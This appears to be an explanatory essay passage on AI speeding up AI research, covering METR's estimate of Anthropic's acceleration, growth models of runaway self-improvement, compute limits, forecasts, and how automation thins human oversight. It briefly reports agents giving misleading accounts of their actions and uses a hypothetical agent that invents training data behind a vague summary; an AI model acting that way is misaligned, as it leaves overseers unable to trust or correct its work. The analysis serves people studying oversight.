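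The slowdown is out of date because the trial used tools from before agents could work for hours on their own. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers a second experiment with later tools. Developers from the original trial finished tasks about 18% sooner with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. The experiment had also become harder to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. They held back tasks where they expected it to help most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than measured.

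The gap between how fast people felt and how fast they were is still relevant, because labs often ask their staff how much AI helps. In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research. One reason was a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions, and METR pointed to its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's case also relied on internal tests and monitoring data that the public couldn't see, according to METR.

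METR then got a much closer look. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free model use, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

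In an assessment published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved held this view.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The qualification "well-specified tasks" is important because the main published measurement comes from benchmarks.

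### How the index measures progress

The measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because models eventually get nearly everything right. The Epoch index combines many benchmarks by estimating a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and slope *α* for each benchmark. It chooses the values that best fit the known scores under this formula:

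$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 190 should score 98%. Scores that close to 100% hardly distinguish good models, but scores on a harder benchmark can. If some models have taken both tests, their scores place both tests on the same scale, so the index can compare models that never took the same test.

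METR compared how quickly the index rose before and after October 2025. If it had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, progress on the index would be 1.9 times as fast. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates from the assessment:

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
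| Range across alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

Under the main estimate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did earlier. The confidence interval does not include the value for no change, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result if the statistical model is right. But the range in the last row shows that the result depends heavily on how METR analyses the data, and an estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

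METR offers two possible reasons why the figure is lower when it includes every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the combined figure a poor guide to Anthropic's own progress. The second explanation would make the result much more alarming than the first.

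An index point also has no fixed meaning outside the index. "Twice as fast" means that the index rises by twice as many points a year, not necessarily that the models become useful twice as quickly. Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work illustrate this. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards the organisation expects of people. The leading models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two that top Epoch AI's capabilities index, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

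The index can also miss progress in a specialised model. Anthropic's August risk report describes Model 2, an unreleased system meant only for internal use. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, or about a month of progress, but showed a big jump on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers. A lab could therefore become much better at automating research while its index score rose only a little.

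METR's tests of public models run into measurement problems too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that skills relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Faster progress doesn't show that AI caused the speedup, since a lab can also buy more chips or hire more people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more when progress first sped up in late 2025.

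The 80% applies only to the extra speed. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the figure that *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives from METR's assessment.

Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very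 uncertain about it.

Outsiders can check only part of the benchmark evidence. Looking just at public models, they can argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that scores from unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. Those scores also help raise the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. But nobody outside can run the unreleased models, and even METR didn't have unrestricted access to them, so readers have to accept some of the most important points on the graph without being able to check them.

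The assessment still has some value despite the redactions. METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate, and it disclosed that the evidence was missing. The assessment also seems to have changed people's minds. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But if METR misjudged the evidence, outside experts have little chance of finding the mistake.

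### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of stronger models, includes an early-warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra sets out the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

- Anthropic observes or expects its overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
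- AI's automation of that research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

On the same day as its assessment, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about whether Anthropic had already reached this point. METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

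Anthropic's public and private versions of its August risk report differed in emphasis. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, said it was more likely too high than too low, and then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

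The criticism is fair, because METR's uncertainty range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could probably find a reasonable analysis that put it there. It could also cite the figure of 1.7 for AI alone and say that AI has not doubled progress by itself. Cotra reads the policy differently and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, because total progress has roughly doubled and AI is probably the main cause. The second condition requires only plausible attribution, which supports her reading. The choice of baseline is more debatable, because METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

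Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. In the papers for its stock-market listing, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### Why weak invention and faster progress can both be true

AI can speed up a lab without contributing any of the ideas. Suppose researchers think of 30 promising ideas in three months but have time to test only ten. If one in ten improves the model, they get one improvement. If agents write the code and look after the experiments, the researchers might test 25 ideas in the same time and get two or three improvements. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do the engineering this requires.

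In the same example, the acceleration might stop once the team is testing all 30 ideas, because more engineering doesn't help unless a person or an AI comes up with better ones. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The outside tests also leave out the researcher who would normally supervise the agent. When the detection agent dismissed an approach after a weak experiment, a colleague could have told it in one sentence to try again with real data. Kirgis and colleagues gave no such advice because they wanted to know what agents can do alone. At Anthropic, a person can step in. An agent that needs occasional correction can save a lot of time even if it fails completely when left alone for six days.

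Anthropic's staff can also use unreleased models without the limits the company placed on Fable 5, and they can run far more experiments than an outside group with a few thousand dollars. These differences could explain part of the gap, but outsiders can't run the tests that would show how much.

Some analysts argue that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra notes that AI capabilities grow both because labs use more training compute and because researchers find ways to get more out of it. If each contributes one unit of progress a year, the total is two. To double that to four while compute keeps growing at its old rate, researchers have to contribute three units instead of one, so their discoveries must come three times as fast. If research had contributed two-thirds of the original progress, the factor would be 2.5.

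Discoveries also depend on both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

With the same compute, tripling the rate of discovery requires nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much AI contributes, Cotra estimates a range of roughly four to nine times as much. Sustaining the faster pace takes still more labour because each new discovery is harder than the last, and Cotra roughly estimates that each researcher at Anthropic now works as if time ran ten times faster. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

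The match with the staff's reports supports the estimate less than it seems to, because METR's own trial showed how unreliable such reports can be. The calculation is also sensitive to its exponent for labour, which is 0.5 (a square root). If labour mattered more than compute, with an exponent of 0.7, tripling the rate of discovery would take about five times the labour instead of nine. If agents helped researchers avoid wasted experiments, the lab would get more from the same chips and would need less extra labour. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

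Kwa (2026), also at METR, starts from the eightfold rise in code per day at Anthropic. If each line is as useful as it used to be, which is a big assumption, Kwa's economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling. A doubling is also far below Cotra's factor of ten, so researchers who accept that Anthropic is speeding up still disagree about by how much.

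METR measured the kind of progress that agents are best at producing. Benchmarks mostly contain problems with clear answers, so software can check within hours whether an agent's change raised a model's score. No similar test can show whether a research question was worth asking, or whether a failed experiment should end a project. Anthropic could therefore be getting twice as fast at improving what benchmarks measure, while its models improve more slowly at the judgement that both of Kirgis and colleagues' papers lacked.

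## Whether faster AI research feeds on itself

METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace. A lab that does this could stay at the new pace, or it could enter a runaway loop, in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The outcome depends mostly on the parts of research that AI can't speed up.

### Amdahl's law and human review

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes *S* times faster:

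$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If 90% of the work runs 10 times faster, the whole runs about 5.3 times faster (1/(0.1 + 0.09)). Even if that 90% took no time, the other 10% would take as long as before, so the whole could run at most 10 times faster.

Suppose a change to a lab's code used to take nine hours to write and test, and one hour for a colleague to review. If agents write and test ten times faster, that work takes 54 minutes and the review still takes 60, so review grows from a tenth of the total time to more than half. If the lab then doubles the agents' speed again, the total falls from 114 minutes to 87. If it instead tells reviewers to spend half as long, the total falls to 84. Checking less carefully therefore saves slightly more time than doubling the agents' speed, and it requires no upfront investment.

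Anthropic reported in June 2026 that human code review had become a bottleneck at the company. Its staff also had far more new ideas and projects than they could pursue.

Amdahl's law treats *p*, the share of the work that is sped up, as fixed, but models keep taking over more of the work. According to METR measurements that Anthropic cites, Claude Opus 3 could complete about half of software tasks that take people about four minutes in March 2024. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of those that take people 12 hours. If *p* rises from 90% to 99%, the maximum speedup rises from 10 times to 100 times. Anthropic argues that progress could compound even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because choosing them is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5%, the maximum speedup would be 20 times.

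Review is different from the other slow parts of research because a lab may have good reasons to keep people doing it. Giving it to AI would raise the maximum speed of research, but people would then rely on one AI system to check another.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

Amdahl's law describes a single speed-up. Growth models describe what happens when the improved software goes back to work on the next improvement. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used one in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. If *A* is the level of AI software and *R* is the amount of research effort, the growth rate of *A* is:

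$$g_A = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The constant δ sets the overall speed. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because people or AI systems working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software twice as good does twice as much research on those chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the formula becomes:

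$$g_A \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Economists usually express this comparison as the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, so progress speeds up only if *r* is above 1.

Take β = 0.5, and suppose the first doubling of the software level takes 12 months. The table compares two values of λ.

| Doubling | λ = 0.7 (*r* = 1.4) | λ = 0.35 (*r* = 0.7) |
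|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 13.3 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 14.8 months |
| Fourth | 7.9 months | 16.4 months |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Sixth | 6.0 months | 20.2 months |

With λ = 0.7, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and the software becomes 1,000 times better in just under six years. With λ = 0.35, each doubling takes 11% more time than the one before, and the same improvement takes almost 17 years.

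The first case, taken literally, reaches infinity in less than eight years, so the model must stop applying before then. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, compare it with the human population, which took 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. Population growth has since slowed, and they expect AI progress to eventually slow too, once it nears physical limits.

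Even if *r* is below 1 and progress is slowing, it could still be much too fast for people to follow. Suppose that automating the research cuts the time for the first doubling from 12 months to 3, and that *r* is 0.7. Progress then slows, but the software doubles 13 times, becoming about 8,000 times better, before a doubling again takes about a year.

### How strong the returns are

Nobody has measured *r* directly for frontier AI research. Davidson and colleagues collect estimates from Epoch AI for older kinds of software: about 1.4 for training image classifiers, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method) and 3.5 for problem solvers. These estimates count only efficiency gains. Better AI software can also do new things, and including that would raise *r*. The limited supply of chips for experiments would lower it. After adjusting for both, the 2025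 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson's range is 0.5 to 2.

Both columns of the table fall inside both ranges, so the estimates don't show whether the loop would accelerate or fade. They are also less reliable than the decimals suggest. A commenter on LessWrong complained that half the inputs to one of the paper's estimates came from asking five lab employees to guess. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also calls the evidence inconclusive, but concludes that developers should prepare for accelerating growth.

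Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration, if people do nothing to slow them down. AI could also design better chips, as Ricursive hopes, and eventually robots could build the chip factories. Because the returns from these feedback loops add together, the estimate rises to about 75% with chip design included and 90% with chip production as well. But a new chip usually takes years to develop, so the chip loops would probably start more slowly.

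*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines this kind of model with the idea behind Amdahl's law. In its model, the loop's strength depends on the smaller of two numbers: how quickly better technology increases effective computing power, and how quickly it relaxes the limit set by tasks that only people can do. If a lab required people to approve every important experiment, the share of work that only people can do would stop shrinking, and in this model the loop could not run away however capable the AI became. The lab would give up a lot of speed by doing this.

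### Whether experiments need more chips

The most serious objection to a software-only loop is that testing ideas takes chips. A lab can run a thousand copies of an AI researcher, but they all need to train models to find out whether their ideas work. If the number of chips stays fixed, most of the copies may end up waiting for them.

In a harsh version of this objection, thinking and experiments are equally important and neither can replace the other. With experiment compute fixed and *L* times as much research labour, total research effort rises by a factor of:

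$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/L}$$

If experiments are the slow half of research, then by Amdahl's law a thousand times as much labour doesn't quite double research effort. In the square-root model that Cotra uses, better thinking can partly make up for fewer experiments, and the same increase in labour raises research effort about 32 times. Much of the dispute is about which model is closer to the truth.

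In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate whether research labour can replace compute. When they counted all research compute equally, the two seemed to be good substitutes. But when they allowed for experiments needing more compute as frontier models grow, the two seemed to be complements, meaning that a lab needs more of both. They had data on too few labs to tell which result was right. Chan and colleagues cite this paper and one by Ho (2026) among those suggesting that the need for compute could dampen the acceleration, but still think some speed-up is plausible.

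Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that labs have already sped up considerably, and that a roughly twofold speed-up from more AI labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. Under the harsh formula, no amount of labour could ever do more than double the speed, and it would be a strange coincidence if Anthropic had already reached that limit. But the argument depends on METR's estimate, and the low end of METR's range is hardly any speed-up. Davidson also thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and says this was always the more plausible version of the objection.

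METR's findings convinced Davidson that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderately changed his view of whether progress would then keep accelerating. His estimate of how much extra research labour a better model provides changed the most. His view of how far that labour can make up for a shortage of chips changed only slightly.

Better researchers could also get more from the same chips by testing ideas on small models and stopping bad experiments early. Today's agents don't reliably do this, as their repeated runs in Epoch AI's test showed.

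Small experiments can also miss methods that are useful only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If a lab's compute stopped growing, the lab would never reach the scale where the next such technique becomes useful. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what research could achieve without more compute, because labs made that progress while their compute was growing quickly.

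Davidson accepts the point but expects the effect to be small. Davidson guesses that labs measure their algorithmic progress every few months, in which case compute grows too little between measurements to inflate the result much. Only the labs know whether that guess is right, and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

AI progress also depends on training data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models using each year's published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026). Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true at frontier labs, AI would have to keep improving training data as well as algorithms for the loop to sustain itself. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of what a frontier model takes,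 so the experiment would have missed methods that help only at larger scales.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence of faster progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reports measurements of pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, going back to GPT-3.5. The loss is the average of −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

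overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is common, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026), fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

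The ratio is high partly because the earlier rate was low. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, slightly more than the first line falls from late 2022 to early 2026. OpenAI's pretraining therefore seems to have made little progress on this measure for nearly three years after GPT-4. The loss has fallen by an average of about 0.06 a year over the four years since GPT-3.5, and the recent rate is less than three times that.

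A long stall followed by rapid progress can happen without a feedback loop. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. gw notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, when progress sped up, as two years of research coming to fruition. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the timing and requires no unusual assumptions about AI.

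AI may still have contributed. OpenAI's researchers credited Codex with helping to produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. But Pachocki's post says that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that it hadn't already done so in 2026. The loss figures alone can't separate the effects of AI, extra chips, better data and a backlog of human ideas.

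They also cover only part of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own loss curve and noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has been trying to explain why the loss broke its trend while broader capability indexes did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as written reasoning. Reasoning can improve a model's answers without lowering its pretraining loss.

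The next year should help distinguish these explanations. If OpenAI was catching up, its progress should slow once it has used up the backlog. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the recent rate and in almost three years at the old one.

### What forecasters and researchers expect

Recent forecasts differ by more than twenty years. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a lot. They gave AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile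 professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) said 2047, assuming it happens this century.

The forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. The institute's milestone requires AI to outperform good lawyers and diplomats too, and a system could replace the best AI researchers without doing that. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before most of the evidence on acceleration came out. But the gap between 2028 and 2050 is too large for definitions alone to explain. The AI Futures Project expects automated research to bring the other abilities quickly, which is the point in dispute. Its update also relies heavily on the estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab, so it doesn't independently confirm METR's finding.

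Someone can predict when AI research will be automated without predicting that progress will then accelerate sharply. Google DeepMind's paper cites surveys in which AI researchers gave a median 20% chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within two years of machines outperforming people at every task.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven researchers mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two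 thought the real difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones, a difficulty that the agents later tested by Kirgis and colleagues had.

Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles. Lab staff said they had seen earlier objections turn out wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a lab, and labs want to impress investors. Academics have an incentive to play down the possibility, and one PhD student said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

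Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, including some they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. Of the 25 interviewed, 20 ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. That may not hold for the field as a whole, because those who agreed to talk were probably unusually interested in the subject. The interviews are also more than a year old. One professor from China said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away and that Chinese companies mainly wanted practical applications. Within about a year, Alibaba's chief executive was calling recursive self-improvement the technical path to superintelligence.

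Half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view expected labs to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reasons for keeping them internal were to maintain an advantage over competitors and to save chips for research instead of using them to serve customers. If labs do keep these models internal, outsiders might learn about a runaway loop only after it had begun. The professor from China expected people to become the bottleneck once AI could run whole research cycles, and predicted that companies would then try to remove them "by all means".

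## How automated development separates people from deployed systems' decisions

When a company takes people out of AI research to save time, it also affects people outside the company, because the resulting models make decisions about them. As AI does more of the development, fewer people can explain why a model refused somebody a loan or stop it from refusing the next person for the same reason, although part of this loss of understanding and control began long before research was automated.

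### One refused loan, four ways to build the software

Suppose a nurse who has moved four times in three years applies for a loan, and the bank's software rejects the application because of the moves. The bank could have come to use this software in several ways.

A credit manager might have written the rule by hand: refuse anyone who has moved more than three times in three years.

Or the bank's analysts might have trained a neural network on 200,000 past loans to predict who would fail to repay. Nobody programmed it to consider moves, but past borrowers who had moved a lot were slightly more likely to default, so the nurse's moves raise the network's estimate of the risk.

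In the third case, an AI agent builds the network. The agent finds few frequent movers in the bank's records, so it has a language model invent 20,000 more, most of whom default. It also writes the training code and the grader, the program that scores the network. An engineer reads a summary that mentions "extra data for sparse groups", sees good test results and approves the network.

In the fourth, a successor to that agent builds the bank's next network and trains it on the old network's scores. Another AI system reviews the work. The data no longer includes the invented borrowers, but the scores are still lower for people who move.

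| How the bank got its software | What a person knew | What a person could have changed | Who could explain the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the rules | The rule and the reason for it | Any rule, in minutes | Anyone who reads the rule |
| People chose the data and the goal | Where the data came from and what the network learned to predict | The data, the goal and the cut-off for refusal | An analyst, in part, by altering one detail of the application at a time |
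| AI chose the data, grader and code, and a person approved them | The summary and the test results | Everything in principle, but in practice only what the summary led them to question | An analyst, in part, after reading the agent's records |
| AI built and reviewed the successor | The goal and the overall results | Whether to use it, switch it off or go back to an older version | Another AI system, whose answer people would struggle to check |

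The biggest loss of explanation comes between the first two rows, before AI does any of the research. An analyst can delete the moves from the nurse's application, see the score recover and conclude that the moves lowered it, but the network contains no written reason why. The analyst can still check the bank's past loans to see whether people who move often default more, and can remove the address history and retrain the network if the pattern seems unfair.

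In the third case, the same check is misleading because the past loans contain too few frequent movers to explain the pattern. The analyst has no reason to suspect 20,000 invented ones without reading the agent's records. In the fourth case, the records of the latest training run don't mention the invented movers, so someone would have to trace the scores back to the earlier network and then to that network's data.

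The first two cases are ordinary practice. The third is invented, but frontier labs already build parts of their own models in a similar way. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured research and development in August 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the grade "led" requires a person to supervise and approve the work but not to understand it. The paper also quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who places Anthropic on the third step of a ladder of AI adoption, where people intervene only for exceptions. On the next step, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands run at once. The full form of the fourth case is conjecture, since Anthropic said in June that AI could not yet build its own successor.

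### A toy calculation

The engineer in the third case approves work at five links: the data, the grader, the code, the tests and the release. Suppose they understand 80% of what they approve at each link, and that what they miss at one link is independent of what they miss at the others. The share they understand all the way through is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

That is about a third. To understand 80% throughout, they would have to understand about 96% at every link.

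The result depends heavily on how much the engineer's gaps in understanding overlap from one link to the next. The engineer understands 80% of the work throughout if the gaps are the same fifth each time, and none of it throughout if the gaps never overlap. The real figure is probably between a third and 80%, because work that is hard to follow at one link is often hard to follow at the next. These numbers are illustrative, and work that nobody understands may still be correct.

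### More output than anyone can read

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI work is likely to overwhelm human oversight well before the work becomes too advanced for experts to judge, which researchers have long worried about. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, known as roon, said staff now have to use one copy of the Astra model to read another's output, although people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

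These remarks come from a few people, who may not be typical, but each describes their own work. Bodkin and colleagues also found signs of thinner review in public software projects.

A reviewer can sometimes check a large dataset by reading a sample. Reading all 20,000 invented borrowers at ten seconds each would take the engineer about 56 hours, but reading a random 200 would take just over half an hour and would almost certainly show that most of the 20,000 default. However, the engineer first has to know that the borrowers are invented, and the summary made that easy to miss.

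AI can also help reviewers catch bugs that people miss. When Anthropic reviewed the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, it found that an automated Claude reviewer could have stopped about a third of them. But a search for bugs might have missed the problem with the loans, because the agent's code worked as designed.

Another reason for optimism, according to Chan and colleagues, is that agents leave logs, written reasoning and other intermediate output that can make their work easier to audit than a person's. An analyst who added dubious data five years ago may have left the bank and forgotten about it, while an agent's log would still contain the command that added the data. Labs can also monitor agents continuously, which most employees would not accept.

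A full record does not mean that anyone understands it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) treats a stored answer as a resource that people must be able to connect to what they know and can do. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that agents' records are long and scattered, and that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of why they acted. Fuller records should therefore help more after the nurse complains, when an investigator knows which decision to trace, than when the engineer approves the network.

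Chan and colleagues note that researchers may use the time automation frees to make models more capable rather than to check work, which would increase the need for oversight. A lab could also limit what its agents produce. *The Final Bottleneck*, a developer's essay, gives the example of Pi, a software project that automatically closes proposed changes from people its maintainers don't already trust. Limits like this slow development, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the burden of oversight can undermine the reason for using autonomous agents. How far volume widens the gap therefore depends partly on how much speed a company is willing to give up.

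### Skills that fade without practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial plant can add to the problems with its human operators instead of solving them. The machines do the routine work, and the operator watches them and takes over when something goes wrong. But taking over requires skill, and Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator moves the output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Automation can therefore leave operators with less practice when the plant needs them to take over.

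Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Using AI impaired their understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't make them significantly faster.

The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, quoted by Willison (2026), describes a student team that, after seven or eight weeks, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but the bigger problem was that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together.

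Both examples involve people who were still learning. Senior engineers who built their skills before AI probably lose them more slowly, so a lab may not notice the problem until those engineers leave. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that organisations will have to invest deliberately in maintaining the expertise that oversight requires. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people regularly do some of the work without AI. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but the study is much weaker evidence about engineers who review training code.

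A good reply is that programmers have lost skills before and software kept working. They once wrote the processor's instructions directly. Now programs called compilers generate those instructions from more readable, higher-level languages, and most programmers would struggle to read the output. Chan and colleagues make this comparison, noting that higher-level languages let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended. They add that compiler bugs are rare but can cause subtle problems.

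The comparison to a compiler works well for some AI-written code. When AlphaEvolve redesigned a circuit, engineers could check that the new version did the same thing as the old one. The comparison works less well when an instruction leaves decisions open. A compiler translates the credit manager's rule without changing who gets a loan, so the programmer stops reading machine code but still makes every decision about loans. An agent asked to improve predictions for groups with little data has to decide what frequent movers are like, which means the engineer hands over some of the loan decisions as well.

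People also came to trust compilers over decades of use. A popular compiler has so many users that somebody else has usually found a bug first, but nobody outside the bank has tested the borrowers this agent invented.

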